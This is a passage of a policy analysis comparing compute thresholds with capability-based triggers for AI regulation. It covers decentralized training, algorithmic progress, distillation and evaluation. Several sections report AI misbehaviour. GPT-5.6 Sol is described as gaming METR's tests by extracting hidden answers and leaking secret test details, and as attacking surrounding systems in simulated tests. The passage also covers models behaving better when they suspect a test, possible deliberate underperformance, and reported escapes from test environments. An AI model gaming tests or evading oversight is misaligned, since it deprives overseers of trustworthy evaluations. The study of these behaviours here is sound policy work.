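Decentralization also wastes some compute. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one node to eight reduced quality about as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as many operations as a single cluster to train an equally good model. A regulator using a fixed FLOP threshold would then overestimate the capability of the network's model, and so err on the side of caution.

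Epoch AI thinks processors are the real constraint. When it wrote, the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a frontier model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It estimated that the network that later finished Covenant-72B was working at about 9 × 10^17 effective FLOP per second, some 300 times slower than the largest AI data centers. Lidin and colleagues' published settings imply a speed of only about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second, with twenty peers each processing 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes. Epoch AI's estimate may be higher because it used the chips' rated speed. At the lower speed, the network was closer to 4,000 times slower than the largest data centers.

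Decentralized training has nonetheless grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in decentralized runs increased 600,000-fold after 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs recently grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favor of decentralized AI, relies on the same growth rates and says the only question is when the gap will close. Some of its evidence is exaggerated. It says Pluralis trained across thousands of processors, while Avraham and colleagues count 330 outside machines over the whole run.

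The 20-fold rate can only continue if the networks keep finding processors. Epoch AI looks at three sources of evidence about how many they might find:

- **Volunteer computing.** Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's generation of models.
- **Paid networks.** The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion. A network with equally valuable AI hardware could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which was still enough for a frontier run in December 2025.
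- **Idle chips.** The world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centers each held less than 2 percent of them. Many chips may sit idle for long periods, but it is hard to say how many a contributor network could actually get.

Epoch AI estimates that today's largest decentralized training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which would sustain their current growth for another three to six years. It thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

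The latest runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and their technical reports appeared 15 months apart, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate, the networks would only keep pace with the frontier. Two runs are a small sample, though, and the trillion-parameter run could change this estimate if it happens.

### Crossing a threshold without reaching the frontier

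Legal thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances, so a decentralized network could cross one while still far behind the best models. If the compute used in decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. If it grew fivefold a year, it would pass 10^25 in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2029. These dates are extrapolated from one run, but at either rate decentralized training would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

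According to Epoch AI's comparisons, a network as large as Folding@home could exceed the European threshold in a hundred days but would need more than a year to exceed the American one. A network on the scale of Bitcoin could comfortably exceed both.

So even if frontier training stays in a few companies' hands, a compute threshold could also apply to other developers. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk don't depend on the provider's revenue, but in the three American states, a startup or a network below the revenue limit would owe only the lighter duties even if its model exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

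### Why the largest runs should stay with a few companies

Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers that can supply enough compute for a frontier model, even if the run is spread across several sites. They think fears about losing track of training are overstated. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers' records cover the large renters.

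A frontier training run split across smaller sites would still be visible. Chips are scarce, suitable sites are hard to find, and each site would still be large. Laying fiber to connect them would require conspicuous construction. This is much less true for someone satisfied with a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to adopt any decentralized training technique that works better than their own, so new methods would not favor outsiders for long. Google DeepMind and Meta already publish research on decentralized training, partly because it helps them reuse older hardware and cope with failures. Outsiders also have to pay for chips, and very fast memory accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced ones.

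The startups' record supports this argument. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that companies working on decentralized training had raised about $145 million in venture capital and aimed to match OpenAI's o3 model by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, finished in 2026, was comparable to Llama 2. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect, which organized INTELLECT-1, did the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for its larger INTELLECT-3 model in a centralized setting.

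### What could weaken that case

Reinforcement learning is the most likely way for frontier training to decentralize. Most of the work in this stage of training is generating attempted answers, which separate computers can do without constant communication. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to help train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way. The machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they are unsure whether decentralization was the cause.

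Transformer warns that if reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, companies may no longer need the huge sites and fiber links that make their runs easy to track. Erdil told Transformer that researchers do not yet understand this kind of training well. Even without those sites, the same companies would probably do the training, but a regulator would lose physical evidence, such as construction and power use, and depend more on company records.

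Heim and Pilz count a dozen companies that can train at the frontier, but the group above a fixed threshold could also become much larger if the projections cited by Crowell & Moring hold. Regulators could still track a few dozen well-known companies, but tracking hundreds of smaller developers that rent chips from many providers would be harder.

Developers that deliberately hide are harder to regulate. Rahman's simulation suggests that a determined developer could exceed compute thresholds using small sites, although it extrapolates published experiments to larger scales than anyone has tested. If such runs became practical, a government trying to prohibit dangerous training would have to monitor smaller clusters or ask internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones. Barnett discusses these options and warns that monitoring smaller clusters would be more difficult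 and intrusive, and that capable adversaries might get around internet monitoring.

Epoch AI draws a more modest conclusion about volunteer networks. It expects decentralized developers to trail the frontier by some distance, probably releasing open weights. It also says their projects limit the size of the models that regulation can cover if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centers. Today's thresholds, however, rely mainly on developers' reports.

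## Training compute as a proxy for capability

Critics of compute thresholds often conflate the complaint that a regulator may be unable to see how much compute a developer used with the complaint that the total, even when public, may be a poor indicator of what the model can do.

Training compute would be a poor guide to capability even if a regulator knew the exact total for every large training run, so better monitoring would not fix the problem. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold, could outperform an older model whose developer used 2 × 10^26 operations and worse methods.

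The total compute of a hidden training run may predict the model's abilities quite well, but the regulator doesn't know it. Whistleblowers, chip records and fines for false reports help the regulator learn the total.

The two problems make each other worse. When a given capability takes less compute, a smaller cluster can produce it, and smaller clusters are easier to hide.

### Better algorithms

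Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Some remove duplicated or worthless text, so that the model learns more from each token. Others change the network itself. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, uses only some of its parameters on each token. A model with a trillion parameters that all work on every token would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. If only a twentieth of them work on each token, training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. The second model will usually be weaker than the first, but much better than an ordinary model of 50 billion parameters trained with the same compute.

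If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. A developer could then reproduce it with about a ninth of the compute specified in the American threshold, and that model would trigger no duties under the American laws.

A common round figure for algorithmic progress is a threefold gain in compute efficiency each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a central estimate close to this. It found that the compute language models needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls that the rate had reached about fourfold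 a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What took 10^26 FLOP takes, after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

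The last two columns are calculated from the yearly rates. At the slow end of the estimates, a threshold can stand for several years, but at the fast end legislators have to revise it almost every session. The data of Ho and colleagues stop before reasoning models appeared, so their estimates describe progress in pre-training only.

Not every developer benefits at these rates. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B on the MMLU exam with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, while the formula gives about 8.4 × 10^23 for the older model. Nearly three years of progress therefore cut the compute by less than half, whereas a threefold yearly trend would have cut it about twentyfold. Training over the internet wastes some operations, and one exam is a narrow comparison. Still, anyone who expects small or hidden groups to reproduce old frontier models with a tenth of the compute has to assume that those groups have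 the leading companies' methods.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, explained the weak-proxy objection at length in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which within a year fell behind Llama 3 8B, a model with less than a twentieth as many parameters. She also pointed out that no model then in use reached the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order, so the order targeted risks that its drafters expected but had not yet seen.

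That last point is now out of date, since a handful of models exceed 10^26. Her proposals are less dated. She recommended replacing fixed numbers with moving thresholds, such as one covering a top percentile of models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

### Operations that count for more than others

In a 2025 article written with the AI policy newsletter of Google DeepMind, which trains AI models itself, Epoch AI accepts that a legislature could handle changes in pre-training methods by revising its compute threshold from time to time. Its main argument is that the training process has changed as well. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more compute fairly reliably produced a better model. Developers now add abilities in several other ways, and researchers do not know how much a given amount of compute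 adds to a model's abilities with each method.

Reasoning training is the clearest case. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1-high from GPT-4o with reasoning training that probably used less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48 percent for GPT-4o to 77 percent for o1-high on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

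The American laws count compute the same way whether a developer uses it to train on more text or to train for reasoning. A developer that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 9 × 10^24 for either purpose reaches a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 came from GPT-4o or published the compute for either, and Epoch AI calls its figures best guesses. Part of the gain also comes from o1-high reasoning for longer before it answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented example. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 10 percent to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

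This distortion may shrink as reasoning training grows. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at a tenth of pre-training compute, it would catch up after a single tenfold increase. After that, it could not grow much faster than the developer's total compute budget, so further growth would show up in the total. A law that counts post-training, as the American ones do, would then capture most of the compute the developer used. But it would still weigh every operation equally. Epoch AI worries that if reasoning training stays unusually productive at large scale, a model far below the threshold could surpass the models that legislators had in mind when they set it.

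### Compute that the total leaves out

Developers also spend compute on work that improves a model without being part of its own training run.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" model's scores for every possible next token, which provide much more information than the single token that actually came next in a text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. A full count would include the compute used to train the teacher, produce its scores, and train the student, but regulators usually count only the last of these.

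The gap matters less when one company owns both the teacher and the student. If training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the teacher already makes the company a frontier developer in California, even though the student is not a frontier model. A company that trains a student on another company's teacher does not become a frontier developer through that teacher.

Synthetic data works in a similar way, except that the student trains on text that another model wrote, without that model's scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated such text for Microsoft's small model phi-4, using compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget. Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case. Biden's order, unlike the EU Act, did not count such compute. But it is hard to define which compute counts as synthetic data generation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 trained in practice environments that other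 models had built, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. Developers also use models to filter text or to add worked steps to mathematics problems.

Epoch AI finds that regulatory totals also leave out the compute used for reward models, which are separate models that grade attempted answers during reinforcement learning. The quality of the grading limits what the trained model can learn, and building a reward model may take millions of sample answers. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a general-purpose answer checker for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

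A legislature could add each of these to its definition, but the more complete total would not predict capability much better. Counting a teacher model's 2 × 10^26 FLOP toward every student model would put a tiny phone model above the threshold along with a highly capable one. Nobody yet knows how to weight the parts, which also affect each other. For example, reasoning training achieves more with a strong base model and a good reward model.

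### What users add after training

A model's training compute is final when the developer stops modifying it, but users can still improve its results by spending more computation on each task, either letting the model think longer or asking it many times. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 92 percent. Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognize a correct answer, which is easy when the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests or to break into a system.

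Users can also give a model tools. Anthropic's Claude Code connects Claude models to a programmer's files, external tools and databases. Epoch AI describes the result as a far more capable coding assistant than the model alone, and reports that OpenAI's o3 also does significantly better with tools. Tools add no training compute, so they don't move a model closer to any statutory threshold.

A test that a developer runs without tools before release will underestimate the same product's capabilities for the same reason that training compute does.

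### The dispute over a 10^25 line

In October 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, published a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" In it, he attacked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that Politico had just published (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

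David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. He said the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading frontier models, and that its costs would fall hardest on smaller firms and independent developers, who have less money to absorb them. EconoTimes paraphrases these remarks in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

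Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, the 10^26 threshold in American state laws misses most of a leading company's models, and a threshold of 10^25 looks much less excessive.

Sacks complains that a low threshold covers models that do not need regulating, while McCandlish's figure suggests that a high one misses models that do. Both could be right, because a company may train a few enormous models and release many smaller ones distilled from them. "Most" refers to the number of models, and the strongest ones could all be in the minority above 10^26. They may also count compute differently, since a total that includes only pre-training will be lower than one that adds reasoning training, synthetic data and the training of a teacher model.

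Neither figure settles much, because neither Sacks nor McCandlish has given a total for each model or explained what he counts, and no outsider has checked the numbers. Sacks's ratio measures how far a model is from the largest training runs, not how safe it is. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute of frontier models might be harmless or might give real help with a biological weapon, and only tests of the model could show which. McCandlish's company knows its own totals, but it also has an interest in the answer because it wants the lower threshold. The European Commission may already have some of the missing data, because providers that notify it must estimate their compute and explain their method. If it published even rough ranges, outsiders could test both claims.

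The burden on small firms depends on more than the compute threshold. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal also limited coverage to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Under a statute with that condition, a startup could train a model well above 10^25 without being covered. By "eventually," Sacks may be referring to companies that grow past these limits. Any firm that offers such a model in the EU already faces the European presumption at 10^25, whatever its revenue, so an American threshold at the same level would add less work for that firm.

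McCandlish also said that a California report of November 2026 had found incidents involving models outside the 10^26 line. Such a finding would be better evidence than either man's totals because it concerns what models did, but official statements about the report do not confirm it. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but does not link them to any amount of training compute. Until someone matches incidents to training totals, the claim should be treated as McCandlish's, not as an established finding of the state.

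The report's recommendations also leave open which companies the baseline standards would cover. The governor's office wrote that the state should set them for all AI companies. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes the same standards as binding on every large frontier company, a far smaller group. The legislature, due back on 7 December, would have to decide which group to cover and whether 10^26 still marks the boundary.

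### A filter that can be lowered

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of these criticisms, because a threshold can identify models for scrutiny without predicting what any single model can do. Epoch AI agrees that identifying models for scrutiny is a sensible goal, and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. The developer of a harmless model that the filter selects does some testing and paperwork and then shows that the model is harmless, whereas a dangerous model that the filter misses may go unexamined until it has done damage. This favors a low threshold, provided the duties that follow are light. Sacks's objection is strongest where the duties are heavy or the fixed costs are high.

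The European Commission can change its compute threshold by delegated act. California's yearly threshold reviews are only advisory, so the legislature must still act to make a change. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that efficiency gains could leave riskier models below the state's 10^26 threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold meant to track that capability will be three times too high after one year without an update and nine times too high after two.

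Whether the compute threshold should fall depends on what makes a model dangerous. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms. More developers can reach a given capability, and the developers with the most compute can reach new capabilities first. Someone who mainly fears new capabilities should watch the largest training runs and let the threshold rise with them, roughly as Hooker's percentile would, and this would satisfy Sacks. Someone who fears a particular capability, such as expert help with a pathogen, must lower the threshold as that capability takes less compute to reach.

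Under the second policy, a threshold that starts at 10^26 in 2026 and falls threefold each year would reach about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental prices, a training run of that last size costs about $2.6 million, which a well-funded university group could pay. A threshold that tracks a fixed danger would therefore cover such groups within a few years, and the duties attached to it would have to become lighter as it fell.

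Lowering the compute threshold is also a weaker response to distillation than to better algorithms. A student model that needs 3 percent of its teacher's compute would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the teacher took 10^26. A threshold low enough to cover the student would also cover every ordinary model trained with that much compute, most of them much weaker. To tell the student apart from these models, the regulator would need information besides training compute, such as which model the student learned from or how it performs on a test.

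## Triggers based on evaluated capabilities

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do in a test, so it could catch a small distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But a capability is much harder to define in law than a number of operations.

### The five parts of a capability trigger

A workable capability trigger needs a named ability, a test, a pass mark, a tester and a time for the test. For example, a legislature might want strict security duties for any model that can break into a company's network without human help. The test might be to attack a simulated network of 20 computers, with a pass mark of five successes in ten attempts. A government laboratory could run the test just before the developer first offers the model to customers.

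Changing any of these parts can change which models qualify. A model that succeeds in four of ten attempts is exempt from the duties, though it might have succeeded in six if the laboratory had given it more time. A model might also fail in March and pass in June, after the developer has connected it to better tools. If the statute leaves any part unspecified, whoever specifies it decides how broadly the law applies.

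### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies already use capability triggers in their own safety policies. In OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, the highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

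On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to The Decoder, the test consists of 41 flaws found after 2023 in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Published flaws may have appeared in models' training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also used it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It produced an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

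This trigger describes the ability precisely, but deciding whether a model meets it takes judgment, because the framework does not specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, and decided both that Astra had met the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

OpenAI's duties apply during development as well as before release, so it had to test early. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It said 25 days later that the model met the threshold. Uncertainty is enough to justify the first statement, but the second requires a demonstration, so legislators would have to specify which one starts the obligation.

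Anthropic's policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic does not always try to establish a model's exact level. It released the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the protections it had used for Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

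Anthropic, like OpenAI, makes the decision itself, although outsiders can comment on what it publishes. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion rested mostly on people's failed attempts to get expert-level help from the models. The most recent automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May.

The company can also rewrite the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents, reports that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the description of CB-2. The old wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording looks harder to meet, but neither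 version includes a score, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the threshold moved.

OpenAI's positive finding is also stronger than Anthropic's negative finding on CB-2, because a skeptic with access to the attack Astra wrote could run it and see whether it works. Anthropic's finding depends on testers having asked the right questions, and nobody can check it by building a new weapon that a model designed. Any capability trigger for biological weapons will have to rely on indirect tests like Anthropic's.

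### The European Commission's power to designate

Article 51 of the AI Act contains a capability trigger in addition to its compute presumption at 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* lets regulators evaluate "high impact capabilities" directly, with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

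Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for that decision. *Recital 111* gives examples, including the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. European Commission guidance on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Considering tool use addresses a weakness of compute triggers, since tools add nothing to training compute. But the list mixes abilities with reach, so the Commission could designate a popular model that is not especially capable.

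Unlike in the company frameworks, the Commission makes the decision, and its AI Office can gather the evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to request technical documents and run its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The scientific panel of 60 independent members has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under Article 52, as published by the European Commission, a provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

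The threshold is relative, because Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under a literal reading, a model that gives real help with a pathogen would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities once better models appeared, even though it was no less dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds don't have this problem, because the abilities they describe stay the same as the frontier advances.

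Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a way to measure high-impact capabilities for the EU. They would combine each existing model's scores on a varied set of benchmarks into one number, using a statistical method called principal components analysis to weight the benchmarks. The enforcement authority would choose a reference model as the basis for a threshold, and any model that reached the threshold would be classified as having high-impact capabilities.

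In an invented example, four benchmarks have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference model scores 80, 70, 90 and 95 percent. Its total is 16 + 21 + 27 + 19 = 83. A new model that scores 78, 76, 88 and 92 percent gets 15.6 + 22.8 + 26.4 + 18.4 = 83.2, just over the threshold of 83, although it did worse on three of the four benchmarks.

The benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest cover academic knowledge, science questions, mathematics and short programming problems. None directly tests hacking or weapons work. Like a compute threshold, the method would predict danger from general ability, but it would measure that ability instead of inferring it from compute. The benchmarks would also soon become too easy to be useful, since OpenAI's o1-high had already scored 95 percent on the mathematics benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend updating the approach every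 six months.

### Choosing which models to test

Developers release far more models than anyone can test thoroughly, so someone must choose which to test. Choosing them by their capabilities would require testing them first. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the initial filter must be something regulators can measure easily and early, which rules out capability tests, at least for now.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to choose which open-weight models to test when it compared them with closed ones in July 2026. It picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates to lead the open-weight field in cyber capability, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* This is a sensible way to pick, but it depends on prior knowledge of the models and could overlook an obscure model with one dangerous skill.

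Heim and Koessler propose using compute as the filter. A legislature that distrusts compute as a filter could instead use cheap automated benchmarks, like the set Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, to select models for expensive expert evaluation. The benchmarks would catch strong distilled models that a compute threshold misses, and experts would evaluate only the high scorers. Unlike a compute threshold, this filter works only once a model exists. A dishonest developer could also make its model do badly on the benchmarks so that experts never evaluate it.

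The Commission can also get tips through the channels it has opened for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, and the scientific panel can send it alerts. The circularity objection therefore defeats a law that relies only on expert capability tests, but not one that uses them as a second stage.

### One model, three scores

The time horizon is a widely used measure of what AI models can do on their own. It is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

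GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing hidden code that revealed details of the secret tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts. The last column below applies the estimates to a hypothetical law that covers models with a time horizon above 40 hours.

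| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given | Yes |

The largest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the smallest, whereas two methods of counting training compute might differ by ten percent. METR considers none of them robust measurements and regards figures as high as 270 hours as far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

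A legislature could fix the scoring rule in advance, so that developers at least know how their models will be scored, but each rule has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more scores lower and is more likely to escape regulation, although a habit of breaking out of test environments is a reason to watch it more closely. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming work it did not do. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

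The legislature could also set the threshold in a range where the test works better. If the law covered models above 8 hours, all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed the threshold, though the lower end of the standard method's interval would not. The estimates disagree most near the limits of the test, where the newest models tend to be, so a regulator would have to keep commissioning longer and harder tasks.

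Despite the numbers, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. Such expert judgment may be steadier than a single score, but it is harder for developers to predict, and here some of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model was being evaluated.

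METR's position also shows why the choice of tester matters. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A tester whose findings trigger legal duties would need the right to report them to the regulator without the developer's permission.

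### Abilities that tests fail to find

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A model that succeeds on a test has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, if the testers gave it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. A capability trigger therefore tends to err by missing models that should meet it.

Evaluation results also depend on which version of the model is tested. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into forbidden cyber work, so a tester with only the public product would mostly record refusals. The published results on Astra's hacking ability come from a version with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI offers to selected security professionals. METR likewise received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails. A statute could require developers to give evaluators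 this kind of access, since anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

AISI put little effort into elicitation in its July tests and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated the open-weight models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. Weak elicitation may therefore distort comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute scores, which is a point in favor of the EU's relative standard.

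A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and that they misbehaved less when they thought so. The study examined conduct, such as secretly breaking rules, and provides less evidence about ability. But a model that recognizes a capability test could also underperform on it, and Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against companies that arrange such underperformance.

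METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR could see this because it had access to the model's unedited reasoning, which OpenAI avoids training models to make look better. METR warned that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they could have learned to escape detection. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 percent of simulated hacking tests, and that Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as better alignment, meaning that Astra is more willing to respect the limits people set. That may be right, but the result alone cannot rule out that Astra learned to escape detection.

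The best available response is to treat a demonstrated ability as conclusive and a failure to demonstrate it as provisional. A law could attach duties at once in the first case and require a repeat test with more effort in the second. It could also apply the duties whenever testing cannot rule out the ability, which would put the burden of uncertainty on the developer. That would catch more harmless models, so the duties would have to be light enough to make this acceptable.

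### Improvement after the test

A capability test describes one version of a model on one date. Users can later fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. Recital 111 says people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market.

The European rules on modified models apply only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a dangerous change could go unnoticed. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company could add 10^24 operations of specialized training in hacking without taking on any of a provider's duties. A capability trigger could apply to the modified model, but only if somebody tested it again.

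Legislators can require new tests at fixed intervals and after major changes. This works well enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company knows when it changes the model and can restrict or withdraw it if a later test goes badly. It works poorly for open weights. AISI points out that once a developer publishes weights, others can remove the safeguards and run private copies that no one can monitor. A retest could still warn people about what the model can do, but the developer could not withdraw it.

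### When nobody has to test

The company frameworks and the European rules assume there is a developer that a regulator can question. In the decentralized runs so far, an organization such as Pluralis could have tested the model or let a regulator do so. A network without a coordinator has nobody who is required to run the tests and no budget for them.

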